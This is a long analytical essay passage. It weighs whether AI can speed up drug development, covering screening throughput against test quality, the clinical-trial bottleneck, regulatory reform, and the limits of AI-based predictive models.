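A simpler version of the model shows where the result comes from. Suppose a company tests N candidates and takes only the top scorer into trials. On average, a candidate's true value is ρ times its score, so the winner's expected true value is

ρ × E(max of N)

where E(max of N) is the score that the best of N candidates gets on average. For 1,000 candidates it is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and for 100,000 it is about 4.38. The percentages in the table are the winner's chances of working, if only the best one in 1,000 of all possible candidates is good enough.

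| | Best of 1,000 | Best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.4 | 1.30 (3%) | 1.75 (7%) |
| ρ = 0.54 | 1.75 (6%) | 2.37 (20%) |

At a correlation of 0.4, testing 100,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the average value of the top-scoring candidate from 1.30 to 1.75. Raising the correlation to 0.54 achieves the same gain with the original 1,000. Throughput has such a weak effect because the top score rises very slowly as the number of candidates grows. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 candidates raises it by 35%, and going from there to ten million raises it by only about 21% more.

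Scannell and colleagues apply the same logic to antibiotics. If Domagk's tests had a correlation of 0.8 and the modern screens 0.2, his best dye out of 200 was more likely to work than the best of ten million modern compounds. The formula also favors the dye, giving it about 2.2 and the modern compound 1.1. But the 0.8 and 0.2 are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real correlations.

How much throughput a gain of 0.1 is worth depends heavily on where the test starts. The value of the winner is ρ multiplied by the top score, so what counts is the percentage increase in ρ. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles it, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only an eighth. For a company that now tests 1,000 candidates, this table shows how many it would have to test to get the same benefit without improving the test:

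| Gain in correlation | Candidates needed to match it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | More than 10 billion |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | About 1 million |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | About 23,000 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | About 4,400 |

So the claim that raising a test's correlation by 0.1 does as much good as raising throughput 10 to 100 times holds for tests of middling quality. The equivalent increase in throughput is smaller for a very good test, and so large for a very bad one that the comparison means little.

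The correlation needed to match the hundredfold screen also depends on how we define success. It is 0.54 if we judge by average value, but about 0.58 if we judge only by the winner's chance of being among the best one in 1,000. A less accurate test leaves more room for luck, which helps when only the very best candidates count. In Scannell and colleagues' own example, an extra 0.1 of correlation was worth 40 times the throughput. Judged by average value, it would be worth nearly 80 times.

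None of this shows what either improvement would cost. Companies were able to buy a hundredfold increase in throughput, but no supplier sells a 0.1 increase in correlation, and a company that achieved one might not notice. Scannell and colleagues say it would take sample sizes in the hundreds to tell a test with a correlation of 0.7 from one with 0.5, a difference they estimate could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug entering Phase 1. (Several of them have worked for or owned shares in firms that could profit if drug companies took their advice.) If AI makes throughput almost free and better tests stay expensive, it could still be sensible for a company with reasonably good tests to buy throughput.

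### What the history can't settle

The model shows that throughput could have been nearly useless. It is harder to tell whether it actually was, because so much else changed at the same time.

In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Researchers doing wrong things more efficiently* (2016), Scannell offered only two explanations for Eroom's law. Either researchers are running out of things to discover, and better technology only delays the inevitable, or they are choosing their science and technology poorly, and so doing the wrong things more efficiently. He argued that the more one rejects either explanation, the more one has to accept the other. But technology that delays a decline is still useful, so only the second explanation is evidence against the value of higher throughput. His own list of four causes also includes regulation and competition from generics, which could raise costs even if researchers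 had plenty left to discover and chose their tools well.

A rising standard can hide a real gain from screening. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidates at a correlation of 0.4, and any drug in the top 1% is good enough to sell. The candidate that scores highest has about a 13% chance of being good enough. Decades later, cheap generics have raised the standard to the top 0.1%, and the company tests 100,000 candidates. The chance is now about 7%, but it would have been about 3% if the company still tested only 1,000. An outsider who saw the success rate nearly halve despite enormous investment in screening might conclude that the investment was wasted.

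Scannell and Bosley's own theory of the decline also allows for hidden gains. They suggest that good tests fall out of use because they succeed. Animal models of stomach acid, for example, led to drugs so effective that there was little reason to look for more. Bad tests never lead to a cure, so researchers go on using them, sometimes for decades, and the average quality of the tests in use falls. In the worked example, a drop in the correlation from 0.54 to 0.4 exactly cancels a hundredfold increase in throughput. If this is what happened, the decline would have been steeper without the robots.

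Scannell and Bosley also suspect that companies chose worse tests *because* those tests were faster and cheaper. If so, the pursuit of throughput itself did harm. This seems to have happened with antibiotics, where the industry had tests on live bacteria and infected animals but moved away from them. For most other diseases, we can't tell how much of the decline in test quality companies chose and how much they couldn't avoid.

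The authors call all of this a hypothesis, and it's close to the "low-hanging fruit" explanation that they criticise. They object that people who offer that explanation rarely specify what the fruit is, and then judge how high it hangs by how hard it was to pick. In their own version, the fruit is diseases with good tests. This is an improvement, because researchers could in principle measure how good a test is. But they have rarely done so, and anyone who infers that a test was bad from the failure of its drugs is making the same circular argument.

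During the golden age of drug discovery, researchers also had the advantage of testing compounds directly in people. According to Drug Target Review, they discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving people compounds and observing the effects. Very few compounds were tested this way, but the results predicted human responses as well as any test could, since "people are a pretty good model of people." Companies abandoned the practice mainly for ethical and legal reasons. Some of the later decline therefore resulted from protecting patients, and would have happened regardless of any changes in screening.

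### When mass screening worked

Throughput clearly helped in the search for hepatitis C drugs. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but couldn't reliably grow it in cultured cells, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. They could make some of the viral proteins separately, but tests on isolated proteins tend to predict poorly which drugs will work, as they do with bacteria.

About ten years later, Lohmann and colleagues made the first hepatitis C "replicon", a cut-down version of the virus's genetic material that copies itself inside a cell but can't produce a whole virus. Researchers can add a gene that makes the cell glow when copying is under way, which makes replicon tests easy to automate. Companies used replicons in high-throughput screens and to improve the best compounds. Scannell and colleagues say replicons were critical in discovering most of the first wave of drugs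 that attack the virus directly, and in developing all of them. These drugs cure the disease quickly, and patients tolerate them far better than the older treatment.

A replicon is less realistic than a whole infected cell, but it keeps the part of the virus that the drugs have to stop. It also gave consistent results when tests were repeated, which the earlier cell cultures often didn't.

The first table supports Scannell's point that good tests and high throughput are most powerful together. The larger screen alone raises the chance of success from 3% to 7%, and the better test alone raises it to 6%, but the two together raise it to 20%. Antibiotic researchers have moved toward this combination since the failures of the 1990s by running very large screens on live bacteria.

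### A bigger screen or a better judge

Some uses of AI are clearly ways to screen more compounds. A program that predicts the result of a laboratory test can score millions of compounds that nobody has made. But unless it has learned something about patients from elsewhere, it can't predict their response better than the test itself does. Suppose its predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with the laboratory test, and the test has a correlation of 0.3 with results in patients. The program's correlation with results in patients is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. Using the program to choose the best of a million compounds gives an average value of about 1.3, compared with 1.0 for running the laboratory test on 1,000. A laboratory test with a correlation of 0.5 with results in patients would do better still, giving 1.6 with only 1,000 compounds.

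Scannell complains about AI firms that choose tests because they are easy to automate. Those firms end up with a bigger screen of this kind. He told Lubroth that he is more enthusiastic about firms that start from human data or realistic biology and then use AI to get more out of it. He names five, three of which he advises, and admits that he is mostly guessing from the outside.

AI systems that come up with hypotheses may also just give researchers more ideas to put through the same poor tests. In his OECD essay, Scannell points out that it's already fairly easy to propose ideas for treating diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's. Researchers lack a way to tell which few of them are any good without expensive human trials.

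But AI labour could also judge the tests, which no screening robot could do. In their model, Scannell and colleagues count anything that scores candidates as a decision tool with its own predictive validity, even a scientist's gut feeling or a management committee's vote. Someone reviewing the stroke research could have noticed that the animals got tirilazad within minutes and the patients only after hours, and trusted the animal results less. An AI system that did this for every experiment a company relied on would improve the choice of candidates without anyone inventing a new test.

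However, researchers sometimes know that their tests are poor. Scannell told Lubroth that the industry people he met who worked with disease models generally knew more about them than he did. They had to ignore what they knew, or their managers ignored it, and few would call their own models rubbish for fear of having their projects cut. An AI reviewer wouldn't have to worry about losing its job, but the managers reading its assessment would still want to protect their budgets. And for some diseases there is no good test to choose. Hepatitis C researchers knew their cell cultures were inadequate, but it still took them about a decade to get a better one.

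## How far human trials limit the speed-up

Even with a perfect method of choosing drugs, companies would still have to run years of human trials. Many people who doubt that AI will transform medicine think trials are the bottleneck, the step whose speed or capacity limits the whole process however much the other steps improve. This limit is fairly easy to calculate, but it differs greatly depending on whether we measure how soon a new drug arrives or how many arrive.

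### Where the time and money go

In *Drug Development*, a report for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), Sertkaya and Berger (2024) estimate how long each stage takes and what it costs. The table combines their estimates with The Century of Biology's breakdown of those costs. The costs are for one successful drug and exclude failures and the cost of capital.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost | Share of cost |
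|---|---|---|---|
| Non-clinical work | 31 | $12 million | 7% |
| Phases 1 and 2 | 44 | $27 million | 16% |
| Phase 3 | 26 | $90 million | 52% |
| FDA review | 16 | $5 million | 3% |
| Studies after approval | – | $39 million | 22% |

The three trial phases make up 68% of the cost, and studies after approval add another 22%. A drug takes about 117 months, or just under ten years, to get from the start of non-clinical work to approval. Individual phases last longer than the table suggests (Phase 3 lasts 38 months) because they overlap. The review time of 16 months is longer than OpenAI's figure of ten because Sertkaya and Berger include the time companies spend answering the FDA's questions.

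The 7% understates laboratory work's share of the cost of a new drug because it leaves out the drugs that fail. About ten drugs enter trials for each one that reaches the market, so the cost of each approval includes at least ten lots of non-clinical work, or $118 million. It includes fewer than two Phase 3 programmes, because most failures happen earlier and more than half the drugs that reach Phase 3 pass it. Sertkaya and Berger cite an older estimate by DiMasi and colleagues that includes failures and puts the clinical share of R&D costs at 69%, which leaves 31% for non-clinical work.

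### How much sooner a drug could arrive

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including five for discovery. If AI cut discovery time to zero, the other seven years would remain, and the whole process would be about 1.7 times as fast (12/7). With Sertkaya and Berger's durations, it would be only about 1.4 times as fast (117/86).

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

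1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies the law to reading papers and coming up with hypotheses. If these tasks take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

So large gains have to come from the trials. The next table shows how the 117 months would change under several assumptions, all of which generously allow non-clinical work to take no time.

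| Assumption | Total months | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Trials and review stay the same | 86 | 1.4 |
| Trials take half as long | 51 | 2.3 |
| Three phases of one year each, same review | 52 | 2.2 |
| One year for everything | 12 | 9.8 |

Amdahl's law limits how soon each drug arrives but not how many arrive, because companies can run trials side by side. If AI produced ten times as many good drugs and somebody paid to test them all, patients would wait seven years for the first and then get ten times as many new drugs every year. Money, trial sites and willing patients limit how many drugs companies can test.

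The delay still matters a lot for Amodei's forecast of a tenfold acceleration. He expects researchers to need "a few tries", learning from each trial before designing the next drug. A decade leaves time for only one try if trials take seven years, but for several if they take one.

### What better choices could do

AI could also raise the share of drugs that pass. If one in ten now succeeds, choosing perfectly would give ten times as many approvals from the same number of trial programmes. That is the most that selection alone can do, because no more than all of them can succeed. (With OpenAI's success rate of 7.9%, the maximum is nearly 13.)

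Perfect selection of drugs would give about four times as many approvals per dollar, rather than ten times, because most failures never reach Phase 3 and so cost less than successes. Suppose a company takes ten drugs through Phase 2, at $39 million each including the laboratory work, and runs 1.7 Phase 3 programmes to get one approval. It spends roughly $550 million. A drug certain to succeed would cost about $135 million to bring to approval, or about a quarter as much. This agrees with the estimate in *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* that failures account for about 75% of a drug's cost.

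A fourfold gain would be enormous by the industry's standards, though it would undo only 18 of the 60 years of Eroom's law. A larger gain requires cheaper trials. A company that knew its drugs would work might be able to run smaller trials, but Amodei and his critics disagree about this.

### What takes the time in a trial

To set up a trial, a company has to write the protocol (the detailed plan), get approval from ethics committees and negotiate contracts with hospitals. Then it recruits patients, treats them and follows them long enough to see an effect. Finally, it analyses the results and submits them for review.

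Much of the work of setting up a trial is paperwork. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan for speeding up early trials, estimates that ethics approval, contracts and similar requirements can add up to 13 months before the first American patient enrols. The National Cancer Institute recommends that a site take 90 days to get ready, but some take well over 160. AI can draft documents and check contracts, but it can't make a hospital's lawyers respond.

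AI is also promising for recruitment, because it can search health records for eligible patients and suggest which hospitals are likely to find them. It is less clear whether AI can persuade busy doctors to refer their patients, or persuade patients to travel a long way for a treatment that might be a placebo. HHS lists doctors' lack of time and patients' costs, including travel, among the obstacles to recruitment.

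*AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the company Formation Bio claims to save up to half of a trial's time by using AI for recruitment, regulatory filings and other administration. The company is describing its own product, and "up to" could cover a wide range of results. But if every trial ran twice as fast, drugs would reach patients about 35 months sooner, compared with about 31 months sooner if laboratory work were eliminated altogether.

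Formation Bio doesn't try to shorten the period in which patients take the drug. The length of that period depends on how fast the disease progresses and how large the drug's effect is. Better trial administration can't change either, but a better drug can have a larger effect.

### Amodei's one-year trials

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so showing that the benefit is real and worth having takes a huge study. When a drug works very well, the trial can be smaller and approval is easier. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which were available after nine months. He thinks even that was too slow, but expects highly effective drugs to take about a year from start to finish.

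In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that as AI gets better at designing drugs, trials will get much faster: "let's say, they will take one year."

The statistics support him on trial size. In a trial that counts events such as fractures or deaths, the number of events needed is roughly

42 / (ln h)²

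where h is the event rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. (This gives a 90% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of significance, with half the participants taking the drug.) Suppose 6% of the people who don't take a new bone drug would have a fracture within three years:

| Reduction in fractures | Fractures needed | Participants in a three-year trial |
|---|---|---|
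| 20% | 840 | 15,600 |
| 50% | 87 | 1,900 |
| 80% | 16 | 450 |

A drug that halves the fracture rate needs about an eighth as many trial participants as one that cuts it by a fifth. The company could instead enroll more people and finish sooner. With 15,600 participants and a drug that worked immediately, the 87 fractures needed would occur in less than five months.

But a trial also has to be large to detect rare side effects, however effective the drug is. In the 450-person trial, about 225 people take the drug. If it causes liver failure in one person in 200, there is about a one in three chance that none of them will develop it. Regulators might accept that risk for a drug against a deadly cancer, but they shouldn't for one that millions of healthy people will take for decades.

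The COVID-19 vaccines are a weaker example of fast development than they seem. They took nine months, while ASPE, the planning office of the US health department, estimates that a new vaccine normally takes ten years, about 13 times as long. Their trials enrolled tens of thousands of people and got quick results because the vaccines worked well and the virus was spreading so fast that enough unvaccinated participants soon caught it. Governments also paid for factories before the results were in, and regulators gave the vaccines priority. After nine months the vaccines had only emergency authorisation, and full approval in the United States followed in 2021. The example shows that a very effective product can be developed quickly when infections are common, money is plentiful and everyone is in a hurry, but a very effective Alzheimer's drug would have none of these conditions.

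### Teslo's reply

The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo answered Amodei the same month in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A company may be almost certain that its drug works and still have to recruit 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, ship temperature-sensitive vials to each hospital and wait for the results.

Teslo doubts, for two reasons, that drugs could become so reliable that trials are only a formality. First, AI would need far more data from early human trials to predict results that well, and those trials are slow too. Second, every drug would still have to show a benefit on an endpoint, the outcome that a trial measures. For chronic diseases, the endpoints that matter most, such as disability and death, can take years to appear.

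A drug's chance of passing its trials and the speed of those trials are different things, but they are related because both depend partly on the size of the drug's effect. A drug that is certain to work but has a tiny effect still needs a large trial, however confident the company is. If AI produces drugs with large effects, they will be both more likely to pass and quicker to test. Amodei's argument depends on large effects, so showing that AI picks drugs that pass more often wouldn't be enough to support it.

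One counterargument, from a reader's comment published by Asimov Press, is that nobody will insist on 15 years of follow-up if a drug for a chronic disease makes every patient perfectly healthy within months. This is persuasive for people who are already ill, but it doesn't work for prevention, where participants start out healthy and most would still be healthy a few months later without the drug.

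Amodei has since moved some way towards Teslo's view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written later in 2026, he still expects drugs with larger effects to need smaller trials. But he says that testing and approval typically take seven to eight years, and that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload this system". The two now mostly agree that regulation has to change, but still differ over how much time better drugs would save without reform.

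### Osteoporosis and ageing

Teslo uses osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many women after menopause, as a test case because it has a very good animal model. Rats without ovaries lose bone and respond to drugs much as these women do. Phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% for drugs in general.

Poor selection does not seem to be the only problem. If it were, companies should be eager to work on osteoporosis, but Teslo counts just two drugs in late-stage development. She blames the cost of trials, which even a successful drug may not earn back. The trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

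This is good evidence that predictive validity isn't enough by itself, but trial costs may not explain the whole shortage of new osteoporosis drugs. Several older drugs are now cheap generics, so a new one has to compete with them for sales. It also needs bigger trials, because it has to improve on a treatment that already prevents many fractures. Both are examples of the "better than the Beatles" problem, and AI would have to find a much better drug to overcome it.

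Teslo cites a 2015 study of surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as tumour size or bone density that stand in for what patients care about. The FDA used them in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research investment. The researchers estimated that getting a drug to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Teslo expects that if AI makes drugs better without making trials faster, investment will keep going to diseases with quick endpoints.

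Ageing is the hardest case. Teslo thinks that proving a drug makes people live longer would mean following large numbers of people for decades. A spectacularly effective drug might need less time, depending on how it works.

Suppose a trial enrols 20,000 people aged 70. About 2% of people that age die each year, and the death rate doubles roughly every eight years. A drug that made their bodies 20 years younger would cut their death rate by more than 80%, and the trial would detect this within a few months. A drug that halved the speed of ageing would be almost as impressive, but after a year its users' bodies would be only six months younger than the control group's, and their death rate only 4% lower. By a rough calculation, that trial would take between five and six years, or about 14 years if the drug slowed ageing by 10%.

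Amodei thinks research on ageing may most need a reliable biomarker, a biological measurement that shows how fast someone is ageing, so that researchers don't have to wait for people to die. He wants one that drug developers can't game by improving the measurement without improving health. Any surrogate endpoint carries a serious risk of this. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack made patients more likely to die.

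AI could help find a good biomarker of ageing by searching large health datasets. But proving that a change in the biomarker leads to longer life would take a long trial, at least the first time. After that, other companies could use the biomarker for similar drugs, and their trials could be much shorter.

### Who gains from cheaper discovery

The Century of Biology offers an explanation for why investors put so much money into AI for drug discovery if trials are the bottleneck. Its author, who invests in early-stage biotech firms and so has an interest in the answer, agrees that the rising cost of trials is the main cause of Eroom's law. But small firms usually sell their drugs to large companies before Phase 3, so they don't pay for that phase, which is the most expensive. Non-clinical work accounts for about 30% of spending on a successful drug up to the end of Phase 2.

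Halving the cost of non-clinical work would therefore cut a small firm's costs by about 15%, but the total cost of the drug by only about 3%. The saving for small firms matters because they now submit roughly two thirds of the plans for Phase 1 trials. Cheaper discovery could let more small firms start and pursue ideas that large companies ignore. GLP-1 drugs came from two large companies, but he points out that investors had neglected obesity because few large companies wanted to buy obesity drugs.

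But a small firm can profit without patients benefiting. If large companies can afford only so many Phase 3 trials, extra candidates at the end of Phase 2 will mostly compete for the same places. Ben Liu, the head of Formation Bio, recalls pitching a promising drug to a large company and hearing that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. Liu has a commercial interest in this account because his company runs trials. Patients would still gain if the extra choice let the company replace a mediocre candidate with a better one.

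The Century of Biology accepts that human trials limit the speed-up. It asks whether drug approvals could rise from about 50 a year to 500 if trials became ten times cheaper and many of them five times faster. In this thought experiment, small firms could afford to test and sell their own drugs, and almost all of the gain comes from cheaper and faster trials.

### What regulators have changed

Most of the recent American reforms aim to get drugs into human trials sooner. In December 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on reducing animal studies for monoclonal antibodies, a common type of biological drug. It issued draft guidance on alternatives to animal testing in March 2026, and on safety studies for certain cancer drugs in May. HHS has announced a pilot in which hospitals and other research institutions help companies prepare applications for first human trials, and the FDA reviews each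 part as it arrives.

The FDA believes that requiring only the data needed to make Phase 1 trials safe could save companies 6 to 12 months. That would make a ten-year process 5% to 11% faster. HHS also plans to simplify ethics review and make later trials easier to join, but hasn't given a comparable estimate of the time saved. None of these measures shortens the time it takes for outcomes such as fractures or deaths to occur in a trial.

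Teslo wants the United States to copy Australia, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only has to notify the regulator. HHS reports that Australian trials can start within 70 days of the final protocol. It also says the FDA's formal waiting period is only 30 days. More of the American delay comes from preparing the application, negotiating contracts and getting ethics approval, so replacing permission with notification wouldn't save much time unless those steps changed too.

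For later trials, Amodei suggests that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of some tests. One such method is a "synthetic control arm", which uses data from earlier patients instead of giving some participants a placebo. This could cut recruitment by half or more if the earlier patients are similar enough to the new ones.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) sensibly proposes that the FDA say what uncertainty each trial is meant to resolve, and drop the trial if something else would resolve it equally well. For biosimilars, which are near-copies of existing biological drugs, laboratory comparisons can sometimes make a new trial of effectiveness unnecessary. But only a trial can show whether an Alzheimer's drug works if its mechanism has never been tested in people. The most original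 AI-designed drugs will tend to need trials for the same reason.

Sertkaya and Berger used an expert panel's opinions to estimate how much various reforms could reduce the cost of developing a drug. The largest saving, 27%, would come from more efficient FDA review and better communication with companies. Adaptive trials, which researchers can modify as results come in, would save 23%, and simpler protocols 22%. If these three savings were independent, they would reduce costs by 56% and yield 2.3 times as many drugs per dollar. But the savings probably overlap, and companies have already adopted some of the reforms. Surrogate endpoints would save only 13% on average, perhaps because many diseases don't need them.

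### Technical and sociotechnical problems

Better tools alone would not fix two of Scannell's four causes of Eroom's law, cautious regulation and careless spending. These problems are sociotechnical, meaning that the solution also depends on how people and institutions behave. Teslo compares trials with housing in London. Builders there know how to put up houses, but planning rules and local opposition stop them, so a better architect wouldn't help much.

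Bone density involved both kinds of problem. Qualifying it as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Teslo traced the delay to three causes other than the science: different companies owned the trial data, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would benefit all of them, and the regulatory process was long and unclear. AI could have analysed the combined data in an afternoon, but only after someone had persuaded the companies to share it.

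Amodei would object that this treats institutions as fixed. He expects AI to help redesign the trial system, and told Patel that regulators in rich countries find it hard to block something that is clearly the best option and makes a lot of money. COVID-19 vaccines support his view, since institutions that usually took years acted in months. Osteoporosis is evidence against it, because qualifying a single surrogate endpoint took at least 12 years despite millions of patients and a good animal model.

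Faster approval could also lead to stricter rules, as earlier drug scandals did. If regulators approve a wave of AI-designed drugs after small trials and one of them harms people, they may demand larger trials for all the others.

Some delays disappear when people reorganise the work. Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from designing a drug to getting experimental data in 24 hours. AI designs the drug, but the company got the speed by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. Hospitals could prepare for human trials in a similar way, with standard contracts, shared ethics review and lists of patients who have already agreed to hear about new studies. These preparations would remove months of waiting from almost every trial, and most of them don't require AI.

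## Whether AI can make the tests predict better

Faster trials would still mostly test drugs that don't work. In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), Andreas Bender and colleagues, including Scannell and David Shaywitz, modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at each stage of development. According to Shaywitz's summary in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), a higher success rate in trials helped most, especially around Phase 2.

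Much of the AI work is on an earlier and easier problem, finding ligands, which are molecules that bind to a chosen target. Data for this are plentiful, with more than a million ligands with some biological activity listed in public databases. But only a few thousand drugs have ever reached the market, and an AI system could find many more ligands without adding many drugs.

### Good drugs, bad drugs and pass rates

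Scannell described to Lubroth a simple formula for one step of drug development, which comes from his work with John Mellnik on how to value drugs:

P(pass) = P(good) × true positive rate + P(bad) × false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of good candidates that pass the test, and the false positive rate is the share of bad candidates that pass it. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidates, 10% of them good, and its test passes 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones.

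| | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| No good drug missed | 100 | 270 | 27% |
| Half the false positive rate | 80 | 135 | 37% |
| Twice as many candidates | 160 | 540 | 23% |

Doubling the number of candidates does produce twice as many good drugs, but the company also has to pay for twice as many trials. It runs about 4.4 trials for each good drug either way. Halving the false positive rate cuts this to 2.7. (The company could use the extra candidates to set a stricter pass mark, which is where the modest gains from throughput in the ranking model came from.)

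The pass rate alone can't show whether a test predicts well. The original test passes 35% of all candidates. A machine that picks 35% of them at random has the same pass rate, but only 10% of its picks are good.

*Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (Mellnik and Scannell, 2025) makes the same point with a model in which a drug's worth varies continuously. In its example, 39% of drugs pass the trial however well the trial predicts their true worth, but a more predictive trial makes it more likely that a drug that passes is worth having. Raising the trial's correlation with true worth from 0.1 to 0.2 increases this chance by 18% in relative terms, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only 1.5%. By a rough calculation from the paper's assumptions, the chance is about 2.8% at a correlation of 0.1 and 5.7% at 0.9.

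They also model four stages in a row, with numbers chosen to resemble the industry's. A candidate starts with about a 5% chance of making a positive return. That chance rises to 6.3% after it passes the preclinical tests, 10.6% after Phase 1, 24.2% after Phase 2, and 38.4% after Phase 3 and approval. So in this model the preclinical tests, where AI could be used most freely, hardly separate good drugs from bad ones, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

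### Where better predictions could come from

The most developed use of AI here is predicting toxicity. A program takes a compound's chemical structure, or images of stained cells exposed to it, and predicts whether it will damage the liver or another organ. Researchers can check the predictions against drugs with known effects on people. Drug Discovery News describes this use as established and good for deciding what to test first, but not as a full replacement for laboratory tests.

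Better laboratory tests would also give such programs better data to learn from. Ewart and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human liver-chip for predictive toxicology*, tried out a small device containing living human liver cells on 27 drugs that were known to be either toxic or safe. The chip caught 87% of the toxic drugs and raised no false alarms. This is the right kind of check, because it compares the test with what happened in people, but 27 drugs is a small sample. If ten of them were safe, a chip that wrongly flagged 20% of safe drugs would still have had about an 11% chance of clearing all ten. (Scannell was a co-author, and worked with Emulate, which makes the chip, on estimating its financial value.)

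Even a perfect toxicity test would solve only part of the problem. Suppose half of a company's drug candidates are safe, a fifth are effective, and the two properties are unrelated. Then 10% are both safe and effective. If AI removed every unsafe candidate, that share would rise to 20%, and the rest would still fail because they don't work.

Some firms train AI on material from patients to predict which tumours will respond to which drugs. Noetik uses samples of human tumours, and Orakl Oncology, which Scannell advises, grows miniature tumours from patients' cells. Firms can test such a prediction by running a trial in similar patients, or finding an old one with stored samples, and checking whether the patients predicted to respond improved. Scannell gave Lubroth no results for either firm.

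Human genetics can also provide evidence about whether a drug will work. Some people are born with a variant that weakens a particular protein. If they rarely get a certain disease, a drug that blocks the protein might prevent it. AI can help by searching databases that link people's DNA to their health records, and by predicting which variants change how a protein works. Researchers can check genetic evidence against decades of past trials. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it.

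In the step formula, genetic evidence raises the share of good candidates before any test. If it doubled that share from 10% to 20%, then 40% of the drugs that passed the original test would be good, slightly more than if the false positive rate were halved instead.

But a genetic variant acts from birth, and a drug started at 70 may come too late to have the same effect. Some drugs also don't work through a single protein. Shaywitz (2026), in *Useful Fictions or Distorting Frames*, gives the example of clozapine, the only drug approved specifically for schizophrenia that resists other treatment. It binds to at least five families of receptor, and after more than fifty years researchers still disagree about how it works. A company looking for one gene and one target would probably never have found it.

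Companies also concentrate on the targets they trust. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, points out that about a quarter of all drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. According to Shaywitz, she also found that the number of new targets entering development each year fell sharply over a decade, while the total pipeline nearly doubled. If AI only makes it easier to design drugs for well-understood targets, companies will concentrate on those targets even more.

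### Virtual cells and simple baselines

A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a cell will react when researchers switch a gene on or off, or add a drug. Researchers train it on measurements of gene activity in large numbers of single cells, then test how well it predicts the results of experiments they held back from training.

The models did badly in one of the most careful checks. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five large models trained on single-cell data, and two other deep-learning models, in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. None of them beat deliberately simple methods, one of which predicted the effect of changing two genes at once by adding together the effects of changing each gene separately.

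This doesn't show that virtual cells can't work. Newer models may do better, and addition is hard to beat because two genes often act roughly independently. But a model is most useful where addition fails, and the models tested had supposedly learned enough about cells to handle those cases.

Koller would attribute results like this to a lack of coverage. The data include hundreds of millions of cells, but relatively few kinds of change in relatively few kinds of cell. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes about 200 million possible pairs, even before counting differences in dose, timing or disease. And even a perfect virtual cell would only be a model of a cell, so a drug that worked in it could fail in a patient for any of the reasons that drugs fail after working in a dish.

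### Measurements made for machines

Naef and Bronstein (2026), in *Black-box data*, want to change how biologists measure things. They argue that researchers have mostly designed experiments for people to interpret, so the data are clean but limited, and cluster around popular subjects. For example, of 11,016 high-quality structures of proteins bound to small molecules, more than 45% came from ten of the more than 500 protein families.

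AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures that thousands of biologists built over five decades at an estimated cost of up to $50 billion. Nobody is going to spend that much on every question in biology. Naef and Bronstein propose making huge numbers of cheap, noisy measurements that only software can interpret. A similar approach worked for the human genome, where machines read millions of DNA fragments that were each too short to be much use, and a program pieced them together.

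People designed that method, and software did the interpreting. AI might eventually design such methods too. Researchers can check a new one by comparing its output with slower, more accurate measurements of the same thing. Passing this check means that the method measures the cell or protein correctly, but the measurement may still have little to do with how patients fare. (Naef co-founded Proxima, a biotech company that combines AI with this kind of large-scale data, and Bronstein is its chief scientist-in-residence.)

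### AI trained on poor disease models

The main objection is that an AI system trained on poor disease models will learn to predict results in those models. If a drug cures mice but not people, a program trained only on mouse data will correctly predict that the drug works in mice, and will recommend it.

Naef and Bronstein are less worried about bad data. They cite an experiment in which a program learned to read handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, even though it was trained on 100 mislabelled examples for every correctly labelled one. They also quote the biologist Aviv Regev's slogan that "quantity is quality". More data can make up for wrong labels if the errors are random, because the right label is then still the most common one for each digit. If somebody had labelled every 7 as a 1, the program would have learned to read 7s as 1s, and more examples with the same error wouldn't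 have helped.

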